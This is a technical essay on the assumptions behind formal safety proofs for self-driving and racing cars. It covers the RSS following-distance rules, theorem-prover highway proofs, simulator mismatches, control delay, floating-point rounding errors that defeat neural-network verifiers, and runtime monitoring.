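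On the real car, failures began at a much lower speed than in simulation. Using real runs raised the share of failures recognised from 36% to 100%, while both predictors recognised every safe run. The test had only 20 runs, of which either 11 or 14 were failures, judging by the 36% score. Even with 11 out of 11 recognised, the predictor could still miss almost a quarter of all failures, at 95% confidence. The method also gives no bound W that a verifier could use, though its procedure for choosing runs would be a good way to collect the recordings for one.

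### Tracks that are similar for the tyres

A disturbance bound applies to the speeds, steering angles and surfaces on which engineers established it. Let a_test be the highest sideways acceleration at which the recordings on a given floor support W. To use W on a new track with the same floor, the verifier should check that

v² tan δ / 0.45 ≤ a_test

for every speed and steering command in the reachable set. It has to use the controller's actual commands, because a network might steer fully on a gentle curve. The check can run step by step alongside the check for walls. The condition covers steady cornering, so the recordings should also include sudden changes of steering.

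At 2.4 m/s the verified car passes this check on every floor plan if a_test is at least 0.35 g, because it cannot steer more than 15 degrees. A 120-degree turn, or the 100-degree turn that the five-segment proof leaves out, therefore needs no more tyre grip than a 90-degree turn. A team could test a new floor by driving the car at full steering in circles less than 4 m across and through a few quick changes of direction. A corridor needs a new test after its floor is polished, even if its layout is unchanged.

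At 5 m/s, a narrower corridor reduces the car's reserve of grip as well as its distance from the walls. In a right-angle turn between corridors 1.5 m wide, the widest circular arc that stays 30 cm from every wall has a radius of about 3.4 m. Driving it at 5 m/s takes 0.76 g of lateral acceleration, slightly more than the polyurethane tyres can supply. If both corridors are 10 cm narrower, the radius shrinks to 3.0 m and the required acceleration rises to 0.84 g. A proof that varies only the width in the bicycle model would not account for this effect on grip.

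A controller that stays within the limits of the tyres can still be unsafe on a new track. Hildisch and colleagues trained three learned controllers on one track, then ran them on another with the same tyres and no further training. One beat a classical controller after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the team stopped the runs, although the classical controller had completed 20 laps there without leaving the track.

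## Braking rules meant to hold on every road

Covering a range of values with the racing car's proofs requires splitting the range and repeating the computation for each part. A proof that leaves quantities such as speed and braking strength as symbols covers every road and vehicle whose values meet its conditions, so a new road requires new values instead of a new proof.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a braking rule for one car following another that is meant to hold on every road. The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules they developed at the company Mobileye. They wanted a proof of safety because testing takes too long. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it has at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, and would have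 to start again after every change to its planning software.

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, based on a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The car could still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

### Deriving the following distance

Suppose a rear car drives at speed v_r behind a front car with speed v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may still be accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b_r.

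A car that brakes at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car reaches the speed v_r + aρ before it starts to brake, so it travels at most

D_r = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r).

The front car travels at least D_f = v_f² / (2 b_f). The rear car therefore has to keep a distance of

d_min = D_r − D_f,

or zero if this is negative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_r is smaller than b_f. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car then slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. It is therefore enough to check the gap at the start and at the end.

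The following distances are for two cars driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s². The braking values are illustrative.

| Road | Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Wet for both cars | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 45 m |
| Wet, but the front car has good grip | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
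| Ice under the rear car only | 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 312 m |

Rain lengthens both cars' stopping distances, and the two increases partly cancel out. But the rear car can use the 45 m figure only if it can confirm that the front car has also lost grip.

An induction argument shows that the rule protects the car for as long as it drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. When a situation becomes dangerous, the rear car may accelerate during the response time at a rate of at most a, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start again while the situation remains dangerous. The gap equalled d_min when the danger began, so this response prevents a collision. Afterwards the car is either in a safe situation or standing still, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous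 situation.

None of these steps uses a particular number. To cover curved roads, RSS measures a car's position along the lane instead of in a straight line. This works for any lane made of straight sections and arcs if each arc's radius is at least twice the lane's width. It accounts for the road's geometry, but not for how a curve affects a car's braking.

### How one wrong value breaks the guarantee

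*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines which physical facts the formula needs. Intel funded the work and was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye at the time. The table below changes one input at a time in the dry-road example, where the car keeps a distance of 30.0 m.

| Input | Assumed value | True value | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's braking | 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 41.3 m |
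| Front car's braking | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| Rear car's speed | 25 m/s | 26 m/s | 34.9 m |
| Front car's speed | 25 m/s | 24 m/s | 33.1 m |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 33.5 m |

In the first row, the rear car is 11 m too close. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at about 38 km/h after it has stopped. A sensor that overestimates the distance by 2 m also lets the car drive 2 m too close.

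The rear car can lose that 1 m/s² of braking in several ways. Braking at 6 m/s² on a level road requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, so the car brakes less hard on a more slippery road. Gravity also works against the brakes on a downhill slope. If grip limits the braking, a 10% gradient reduces 6 m/s² to about 5. The minimum distance then rises to 36 m if both cars are on the slope, or to 41 m if the front car has already reached level ground.

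Tyres also share their grip between braking and cornering. At 25 m/s, a curve with a radius of 190 m requires 3.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can supply 6 m/s² in total, √(6² − 3.3²) = 5.0 m/s² is left for braking. Koopman and colleagues note that overheated or wet brakes, worn or damaged parts, cold tyres and high tyre pressure can also reduce braking. A map or a weather service would not reveal any of these.

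The front car's braking is even harder to know. Most vehicles cannot brake harder than 1 g, but some with better tyres or brakes may be able to, and a car that hits a boulder fallen onto the road could stop faster than any brakes could stop it. The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on cleared tyre tracks in the snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

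Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses when the rear car has the better brakes, a case that the original derivation excludes. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² but the front car, like an overloaded lorry, at only 4 m/s². The rear car would stop in less distance than the front car, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But during the half-second response the rear car speeds up to 26 m/s while the front car slows to 23 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 0.75 m. It shrinks by another 1.1 m before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed. The safe distance is almost 2 m, and they extend the formula to include this case.

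### Choosing values for the road ahead

A manufacturer could avoid most of these errors by assuming the worst case for every input. In the dry-road example, assuming the front car can stop instantly raises the minimum distance from 30 to 69 m. Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum of more than half a kilometre for a car on ice behind one with good grip. No one would want a car that stayed that far back on a dry summer road, and other drivers would keep cutting in front of it.

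One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a vehicle may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hills. Each region has its own bounds on braking, and the formula gives a distance for the worst case within those bounds. The proof holds whenever the vehicle has selected the right region. This separates the proof from the uncertain task of recognising the current conditions.

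But the vehicle has to switch regions before the conditions change. If it follows at 30 m on dry road and then drives onto ice, the minimum distance becomes 312 m, and the induction no longer applies because it requires a safe starting distance. Koopman and colleagues suggest slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if no sensor has detected ice. They expect a vehicle to combine such prior knowledge with its observations, but leave the mathematics of switching to future work.

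Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions to make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. It does not fix the numbers, so two manufacturers can follow it and still keep different distances on the same road.

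### A highway proof without a time limit

The RSS argument above is a proof on paper. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, proves a similar rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step. They wrote it for a 2025 research challenge about controlling a car on a highway with a neural network.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, in which the formula [α]φ states that φ is true after every possible run of program α. The program can contain differential equations and steps that choose any value from a range, so it can describe a moving car as well as its software. The highway model repeats three steps any number of times:

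1. The other car chooses any acceleration between its strongest braking, −B, and its strongest acceleration.
2. The controlled car may choose a new acceleration, and must do so if T seconds have passed since its last choice.
3. Both cars move according to their equations, without reversing or exceeding the speed limit.

If the controlled car is behind at position x_e, with speed v_e, and can always brake at b or harder, it can stop by the point S_e. The other car, at position x_o with speed v_o, cannot stop before S_o:

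S_e = x_e + v_e² / (2b)

S_o = x_o + v_o² / (2B).

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout every run. Here it requires the cars' current positions and their stopping points both to be at least one car length L apart. The derivatives of the stopping points show why braking preserves it:

dS_e/dt = v_e (1 + a_e / b)

dS_o/dt = v_o (1 + a_o / B).

The other car never brakes harder than B, so a_o / B is at least −1 and S_o never moves backwards. While the controlled car brakes at b or harder, a_e / b is at most −1 and S_e never moves forwards. The distance between the two points therefore cannot shrink even if both cars keep changing how hard they brake, which is why the proof allows the brake force to vary within its bounds.

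When the controlled car is not braking, S_e moves forwards. In T seconds at a constant acceleration a it moves by

(1 + a/b)(v_e T + ½ a T²),

provided the car is still moving at the end. The controller may choose a only if S_e would still be at least L behind S_o after that. If the controller runs again sooner, S_e has moved less, so irregular reaction times are safe as long as none exceeds T.

With the earlier dry-road values and T = 0.5 seconds, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² if the gap between the bumpers is more than 30 m. This threshold equals the RSS distance, because the two formulas are the same when a is the largest permitted acceleration. Between 25.5 and 30 m the car may hold its speed, and between 13 and 25.5 m it must brake. At less than 13 m even braking might not prevent a crash, so the theorem excludes such starting states.

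The invariant is true at the start and each pass through the three steps preserves it, so it is true after any number of passes. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas the racing car's first proof covered 7 seconds. According to the published timings, the theorem prover checked all eight of the study's proofs in about three minutes, compared with 36,500 core-hours for the five track segments. This comparison overstates the highway proof's advantage, because that proof has no laser rays to model and people had to find the invariant themselves.

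A second theorem covers the case where the other car is behind the controlled car. The other car may accelerate as hard as it can, and the controlled car avoids it by speeding up. RSS does not require a car to do this because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, a car that has to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front may be unable to do both. The highway theorems cover only one other car at a time, so they do not resolve this conflict.

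### Two networks that had never crashed

The highway theorem covers every controller that chooses only permitted accelerations. To apply it to a neural network, Prebet and colleagues had to show that in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's choice to brake, hold speed or accelerate is permitted. They used a tool called ModelPlex to derive the exact condition from the proof. Checking this condition involves only a single pass through the network, but the result covers the whole closed loop because the invariant already accounts for what happens next. Cheng and Yan also checked a single pass, but they had no invariant, so their result could not cover the whole closed loop.

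Prebet and colleagues trained two networks in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the challenge. They trained the first in the simulator's ordinary traffic. The second was smaller and easier to verify, and they trained it with a front car that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | two layers of 256 | two layers of 16 |
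| Cars considered in the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 simulated runs | 0, with ordinary traffic | 0, with a braking front car |
| Time to find all violations | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of states with a violation | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

They simulated runs from one representative state in each region. Many did not end in a crash, because a choice that the proof does not permit is dangerous only if the front car then brakes hard enough. The regions can differ in size, so their number is a poor measure of how often a network errs. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the second check included more cars and assumed that every car brakes equally hard.

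The first network shows that a statistical guarantee can fail to transfer to harsher conditions. It completed 1,000 runs in ordinary traffic without a crash, so we can say with 95% confidence that it crashes in at most 0.3% of such runs. When Prebet and colleagues made the front car brake hard and limited the controlled car to its weakest guaranteed braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. In all of these runs, the controlled car could have avoided a crash by braking in time.

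The simulator's ordinary traffic explains much of this. Its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn that a front car might. Training with emergency stops removed the crashes in the second set of random tests, but the verifier still found thousands of states that led to a crash.

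### The simulator and the proof described different cars

The challenge's written specification did not match its simulator, and Prebet and colleagues based their model on the specification. In the simulator's default setting, the action "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and another program then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up when its network chooses to brake, because the new target is 15 m/s. The theorem does not apply to such a car, so the team changed the setting and trained new networks.

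The simulator also gave the controlled car its full braking power every time, although the specification allows less. It seemed to start runs from only a small subset of the permitted states, and it occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

With the second network, in 181 runs with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the controlled car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats each car's speed as constant during a step. A braking car therefore travels too far in every step, and the total error is about half the step's duration times the car's initial speed. With ten steps per second, a car braking from 25 m/s travels 1.25 m too far, and one braking from 15 m/s travels 0.75 m too far. If the faster car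 is behind, the simulated gap is half a metre too small. The false crashes disappeared with shorter steps, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also acknowledge that a mismatch between the model and the simulator does not show which is wrong. They trusted their model because it followed the specification, but another project may not have one. Neither the model nor the simulator was compared with a real car, so agreement between them would not have shown that either matches one.

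### What a conditional proof establishes

David Manheim uses RSS to defend provable safety in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. In his three-layer proposal, verified software runs the car's computer, RSS limits what the car may do, and ordinary reliability engineering bounds how often the sensors fail. A neural network could still do the driving, with simpler verified code blocking any command that breaks the rules.

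Such a filter could be so strict that the car barely drives. In the highway simulations, Prebet and colleagues found that one filter prevented every crash and, in ordinary traffic, did not reduce the network's driving score. But the simulations used a single lane, where braking is always available as a fallback.

Manheim originally wrote that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that a car with perfect sensors could still misjudge a slippery road, misunderstand the road's layout, or have to leave the marked road to get around an obstacle. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump in front of the car. He replied that slippery roads and braking belong to the engineering analysis he had already included, and that researchers have worked on both.

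The calculations above support the commenter's point about slippery roads. Even with accurate distance and speed sensors, a car hits the car in front at 38 km/h if it brakes 1 m/s² less strongly than it assumes it can. Changing "have" to "cause" does not solve this, because under RSS a car is responsible if it fails to brake at b_r when it should. A car that fails to do so because it overestimates its grip therefore causes the accident by the rule's definition.

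Manheim's answer works better for brake wear than for ice, because engineers can measure brake wear and estimate its failure rates. Reliability calculations often rely on failures being independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that two components that each fail at a rate of 1/n fail together at 1/n² if their failures are independent. RSS relies on the same idea for its sensors. But fog can blind a camera and a laser sensor at once, and a patch of ice affects all four tyres of every car that crosses it.

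The disagreement about pedestrians is partly about what the proof is meant to show. The commenter first said that RSS ignored pedestrians, then accepted that the paper covers them but objected that it assumes they follow its rules. Manheim replied that no car can both reach its destination and avoid everyone who might leap out from behind an obstacle, so a safe car is one that drives responsibly. This standard is reasonable for assigning blame, but a city cannot use it alone to predict how many pedestrians will be hit, because that also depends on how often people break the rules.

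The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised a broader objection in the comments. A car has to recognise when it meets something new, and he believes nobody can guarantee that a perception system will do so. It also has to predict how toddlers, deer and people on new kinds of vehicle will move. He concluded that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with the general claim but argued that it does not undermine the narrower goal of cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim added the phrase to his title.

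More detailed physics would not remove the assumptions. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a tyre and a road very well, but engineers measure friction coefficients on particular tyres and surfaces instead of calculating them from those laws. The measurement must also hold on the road where the car is driving.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification with respect to that model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model. In the highway study, the world model is the equations for two cars, the specification is that they stay a car length apart, and the verifier is the theorem prover together with the network checker. The definition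 also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, preferably by allowing for more possibilities than can really occur.

A following car can meet this last requirement for some assumptions but not others. If it keeps 69 m instead of 30 m, it no longer matters how hard the front car can brake, as long as the front car does not roll backwards. Extra distance cannot remove the assumption about the following car's own braking, because the required distance grows as b_r gets smaller, and a car that allowed for having no grip at all could never safely follow another.

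## The control computer's sampling, delay and rounding

The highway braking proof lets the controller react at irregular times, provided it never takes longer than a stated limit. The racing-car proofs assume more. Their modelled controller reads the LiDAR exactly ten times a second, its commands take effect at the moment of the reading, and its neural networks calculate without rounding. On a real car the steering command is

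u(t) = controller(h(x(t_k), p)) from t_k + τ_k until t_(k+1) + τ_(k+1).

Here t_k is the time of the k-th reading, and τ_k is the delay before the resulting command turns the wheels. The proofs set t_k to 0.1k seconds and τ_k to zero. They also treat the controller as a function of real numbers, although the car's program rounds them.

### A reading every tenth of a second

The proofs account for the interval between readings because the modelled car holds each command for a tenth of a second. At 2.4 m/s and full steering (15 degrees), the car's heading changes by 0.14 radians (about 8 degrees) before the next command.

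The sampling interval adds much more verification work when a proof has several segments. The controller can detect a new segment only at its first reading after the joint, and by then the car may have driven 2.4 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.24 m into it. Ivanov and colleagues allow for this by making the pre-region 0.25 m longer. They cut the longer region into slices of 0.5 by 0.5 cm, which gives 1,000 proofs for each turn. An idealised controller that detects the joint immediately needed only 20 proofs per turn.

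| Turn | Paths per slice, immediate | Paths per slice, sampled | Hours per slice, immediate | Hours per slice, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 2.30 | 8.22 | 2.18 | 5.80 |
| 90 degrees left | 1.95 | 6.77 | 2.38 | 7.08 |
| 120 degrees right | 3.45 | 12.17 | 2.97 | 12.22 |
| 120 degrees left | 2.15 | 14.62 | 2.87 | 11.41 |

Sampling multiplies the total computing time for the four turns by 175, because there are 50 times as many slices and each takes 3.5 times as long. A slice now contains cars at slightly different distances from the turn, so a given ray may pass the corner one reading earlier for some cars than for others. Verisig then has more paths to follow, and each path takes roughly an hour with or without sampling.

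Reading the LiDAR more often would not obviously help. At twenty readings a second, the car could drive at most 12 cm past a joint undetected. This would halve the number of slices, but each proof would contain twice as many readings and commands.

The proof also depends on the computer's sampling schedule. If the computer skips the first reading after a joint, the car may be 0.48 m into the next segment before the controller can react, about twice as far as the pre-region extends.

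### Commands that take effect late

A real car takes time to collect a scan, compute a command, send it to the steering motor and turn the wheels. At full steering, the heading changes by 2.4 × tan 15° / 0.45 = 1.43 radians per second, so if a command to straighten the wheels takes effect 50 ms late, the car turns 0.07 radians too far. The five-segment proof allows a heading range of only 0.0062 radians when the car enters a segment. At full steering, a delay of just over 4 ms would turn the car through that whole range.

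The car may still enter the next segment correctly, because it can adjust its heading before the joint. With the steering rule from the moved-wall example, the car would drift about 3 cm off its line and take 2 to 2.5 seconds, or 5 to 6 m, to bring its heading back into the permitted range. The 90-degree segment continues for 6.5 m after its inner corner, so there is little room to spare.

That calculation delays only one command. If every command is late by τ, the heading in the same example follows

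dθ/dt = −1.67 y(t − τ) − 4 θ(t − τ).

With a delay, the car steers according to where it was a moment earlier. Under this steering rule, its swings from side to side grow instead of dying out if the delay exceeds about 0.32 seconds. A delay well below that can still take the car outside the sets in the proof.

In *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car*, Paluch, Bolli and colleagues (2024) estimated a perception and actuation delay of 80 ms on a car of this type. Their reference controller plans 20 commands, spaced 20 ms apart. To compensate for this delay, they sent the car the command planned four steps ahead, which suits the state the car should be in when its wheels respond. They trained a neural network to imitate these shifted commands and found the shift essential for a working controller.

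The network runs on a programmable chip in about 4 microseconds, according to the design software, so a faster network would remove almost none of the 80 ms delay. The compensation works only if the 80 ms estimate is right. If the delay is 120 ms, a car moving at 2.4 m/s will be about 10 cm further along than the command allows for.

Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reduced their car's top speed from 2 m/s in simulation to 1.5 m/s on a real track because delays in the communication network made the steering respond late. They don't report the length of the delays, but at the lower speed the car covers a quarter less distance during any delay. The car overtook its opponent in 87% of real attempts and 88% of simulated ones. The team also slowed the opponent from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s, so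 the similar rates don't show that the lower speed made up for the delay. They suggest adding the steering latency to the simulator. The five-segment proof covers only a speed of exactly 2.4 m/s, so it would not apply to a car slowed down to compensate for delay.

### How a cluttered track slows the computer

A neural network with fixed layers does the same number of multiplications for every scan, so its computing time hardly varies. Other programs take longer in some surroundings. Suppose a tracking program compares every object it detects with every object it remembers, at 0.1 ms per comparison, and the rest of the software takes 40 ms. With 10 detected and 10 remembered objects, the command is ready after 50 ms, but with 30 of each it takes 130 ms, longer than the 100 ms between readings. Boxes stacked along the walls could therefore make a proof's timing assumption false, even if they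 are nowhere near the car's path.

The layout can have a similar effect. Paluch and colleagues' car locates itself with a program called AMCL, which compares many guesses about the car's position with the latest scan and uses more guesses when the position is less certain. A long corridor without landmarks could therefore require more computation than one with many corners. Programs that share a processor also slow each other down, so a delay in one can delay another.

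Paluch and colleagues designed their reference controller to run 50 times a second, but on the car's own computer it ran at most 10 times a second, and only by using all the computing power that the position estimate needed. It therefore missed at least four out of five deadlines, and it could not complete laps on the real car. In simulation, it had driven the fastest laps of the three controllers compared.

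### Including the delay in the proof

Engineers first need an upper limit on the delay. Timing analysis calculates the computing part of this limit by finding the slowest route through the program on a model of the processor. This works best if the processor is simple and every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. With caches, shared memory and background programs, the analysis has to include slow cases that may never occur, so the calculated limit can be far above the usual computing time.

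Measuring the delay takes less work, but the result applies only to conditions like those measured. If 300,000 commands in a row arrive on time, which takes about eight hours of driving, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 100,000 is late. This claim holds only if commands are late independently of one another, but a cluttered scene can delay many in a row.

A constant delay adds little to the verification, because the model only has to store the previous command and apply it for the first part of each interval. A varying delay is harder to handle. If it can be anywhere between 20 and 50 ms, the time at which the steering changes is uncertain by 30 ms. This makes the heading uncertain by 0.043 radians when the steering goes from straight ahead to full. Even a 1-degree change of steering adds 0.0028 radians of uncertainty, almost half the range that the five-segment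 proof allows at a joint. The verifier can't slice the range of delays as it would slice the range of an unknown corridor width, because the delay may be different at every step.

Engineers can remove much of the variation in delay by holding every command until a fixed time after the sensor reading it is based on, such as 50 ms. The car then reacts later on average, but they can train and verify the network with that same delay.

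When the control computer misses a deadline, the verifier can assume that the car keeps its previous command. If at most one command is missing in any ten consecutive commands, there are about 614,000 possible patterns of missing commands over the 70 commands of the one-turn proof. Merging similar paths would reduce the work but enlarge the reachable set.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision has 53 binary digits. The computer rounds the result of every operation to a number the format can represent.

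*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples of how rounding changes results. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and single precision keeps only 24. In double precision it is 1. The order of the terms also matters, since in double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

Each neuron adds up many products, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. A simple processor may add them one by one, while a graphics processor adds several groups in parallel and then combines the results. If a proof over real numbers shows that an output is only slightly positive, rounding may make the same network's output positive on one chip and zero or negative on another.

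Changing the number format usually has a larger effect. In single precision, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about half a millionth apart, so a distance of 4 or 5 m is accurate to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used in some AI chips, they are 1/32 apart, so the chip stores the same distance only to the nearest 3 cm or so.

### Verified networks that fail on a real chip

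In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They studied image classifiers and the property that no small change to an image alters the class it is assigned. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning it should either prove the property or find a counterexample.

They darkened each of 64 test images until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network would classify every nearby image the same way. They then searched for a nearby image that the network classified differently, repeating the search for five ways of running the network on ordinary and graphics processors. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, even though MIPVerify had ruled such images out. It succeeded for at least eight images with every implementation, and for 32 with one that runs faster but makes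 larger rounding errors.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, makes cautious approximations and can therefore fail to prove a true property. These approximations kept it from issuing false certificates for the darkened images from the handwritten-digit set, none of which it certified. However, Jia and Rinard obtained a false certificate from it by building a special network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later presented violations for unaltered test images.

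Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the exact network, and practically sound if they contain every output of the network as deployed. To show the difference, they built sums like those above into a digit classifier so that it gives wrong answers when the sums round a particular way. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run with the same software on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

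The tests covered eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed the flaw that depends on precision. Of the three flaws that depend on the order of a sum, all eight detected the easiest, only the last four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest, which did not appear in any of the deployments tested. Verisig was not tested, but its theorem also concerns a network with exact arithmetic.

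These failures required darkened images or manipulated networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how rounding affects ordinary networks, using a certifier that relies on Lipschitz constants and calculates with exact fractions. For three normally trained networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less. There were none for ordinary test images at the sizes people normally certify, between 0.14 and 0.3.

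He then modified the networks by adding a constant of one to four million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In single precision, the large numbers caused rounding errors, and he could refute 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates at the normal sizes. The certifier could not detect the difference because it analyzes the networks only in exact arithmetic.

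### Bounding the rounding or verifying the program

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the certified range. A certificate requires a margin large enough to cover both the output change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error. The check takes milliseconds per input and loses relatively few certificates. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified implementation. The method requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it does not cover the tanh networks in the racing car.

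Szász and colleagues note that existing methods based on interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires the program to always add numbers in the same order. For networks as small as the racing car's, a team could run everything on one processor core and give up the speed of parallel sums. It would still have to recheck the result after changing the chip, the compiler or the software library.

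Fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point, avoid much of this problem. Jia and Rinard suggest spacing the permitted values more than twice the largest possible rounding error apart, so that rounding to the nearest one restores the exact result. The network that Paluch and colleagues put on their chip uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers, and about 80% of its weights are zero to save space. A proof about a full-precision network would not cover this reduced network, so a team has to verify the reduced one itself.

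Another option is to verify the program that runs on the car. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verifiers on 912 tasks with neural-network code. CBMC solved the most, 375 in its best configuration, but raised 69 false alarms. ESBMC made no errors in two of its three configurations, but it solved at most 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on most of the others. PeSCo wrongly confirmed up to 27 properties. The team would still need a closed-loop proof.

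For the racing car, a loose bound on rounding would be enough. The verifier could allow the steering to be wrong by up to 0.01 degrees at every step, which would use less than 2% of the error that the example steering rule can tolerate within the 8 cm band at a joint. The segment predictor needs a separate check because a tiny rounding error can change its prediction when two outputs are almost equal. The proof already covers many such cases because it allows for wrong predictions.

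### Which assumption matters most for the racing car

All of these errors affect the car's heading, so their sizes can be compared. The third row uses the LiDAR on Paluch and colleagues' car. This LiDAR completes 40 scans a second, so the latest scan can be 25 ms old when the controller reads it.

| Cause | Possible heading error at 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|
| One missed command at full steering | 0.14 rad |
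| 80 ms delay at full steering | 0.11 rad |
| Scan 25 ms old at full steering | 0.04 rad |
| Steering error of 0.01 degrees for 0.1 s | 0.0001 rad |

Delay matters most because it affects every command. A missed command could do slightly more damage, but a network this small should rarely miss a deadline unless other programs occupy the processor. Rounding would matter more if the team changed the number format or accepted a network from an untrusted source.

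The hallway tests suggest that delay alone does not make the car hit a wall at this speed. The real car must have had some delay, yet it crashed only a few times when the reflective surfaces were covered, and the team traced those crashes to LiDAR faults. The five-segment proof leaves much less room for late steering. Before relying on that proof, a team could measure the delay by suddenly placing a board in front of the stationary car and filming how long its wheels take to move.

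## Checking the assumptions while the vehicle drives

A team can measure steering delay, tyre grip and camera error before it relies on a proof. But all three can change during a drive, and the team may have no measurements for a new track. A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a proof's assumptions appear to hold while the vehicle drives. With a monitor, a vehicle might be able to use an old proof on a track nobody verified, provided it can react in time when a check fails.

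### A formula that compares two measurements

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive a monitor from the proved model itself. Suppose the program α describes one round of the model, in which the controller chooses a command and the vehicle then moves. The monitor takes two consecutive measured states, x and x⁺, and checks

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).

The angle brackets mean that at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺, whereas the square brackets in the highway proof referred to every run. A theorem prover turns this condition into ordinary arithmetic before the drive, so the vehicle only has to check a few inequalities using its measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of the RSS driving rules, contrasts this with online reachability analysis, which does the heavy computation during the drive.

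Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the formulas for a car that drives straight towards an obstacle. The car is at position p with speed v, and the obstacle is at o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. A disturbance changes the car's acceleration by an unknown amount d. In the version below, d is between −D and D.

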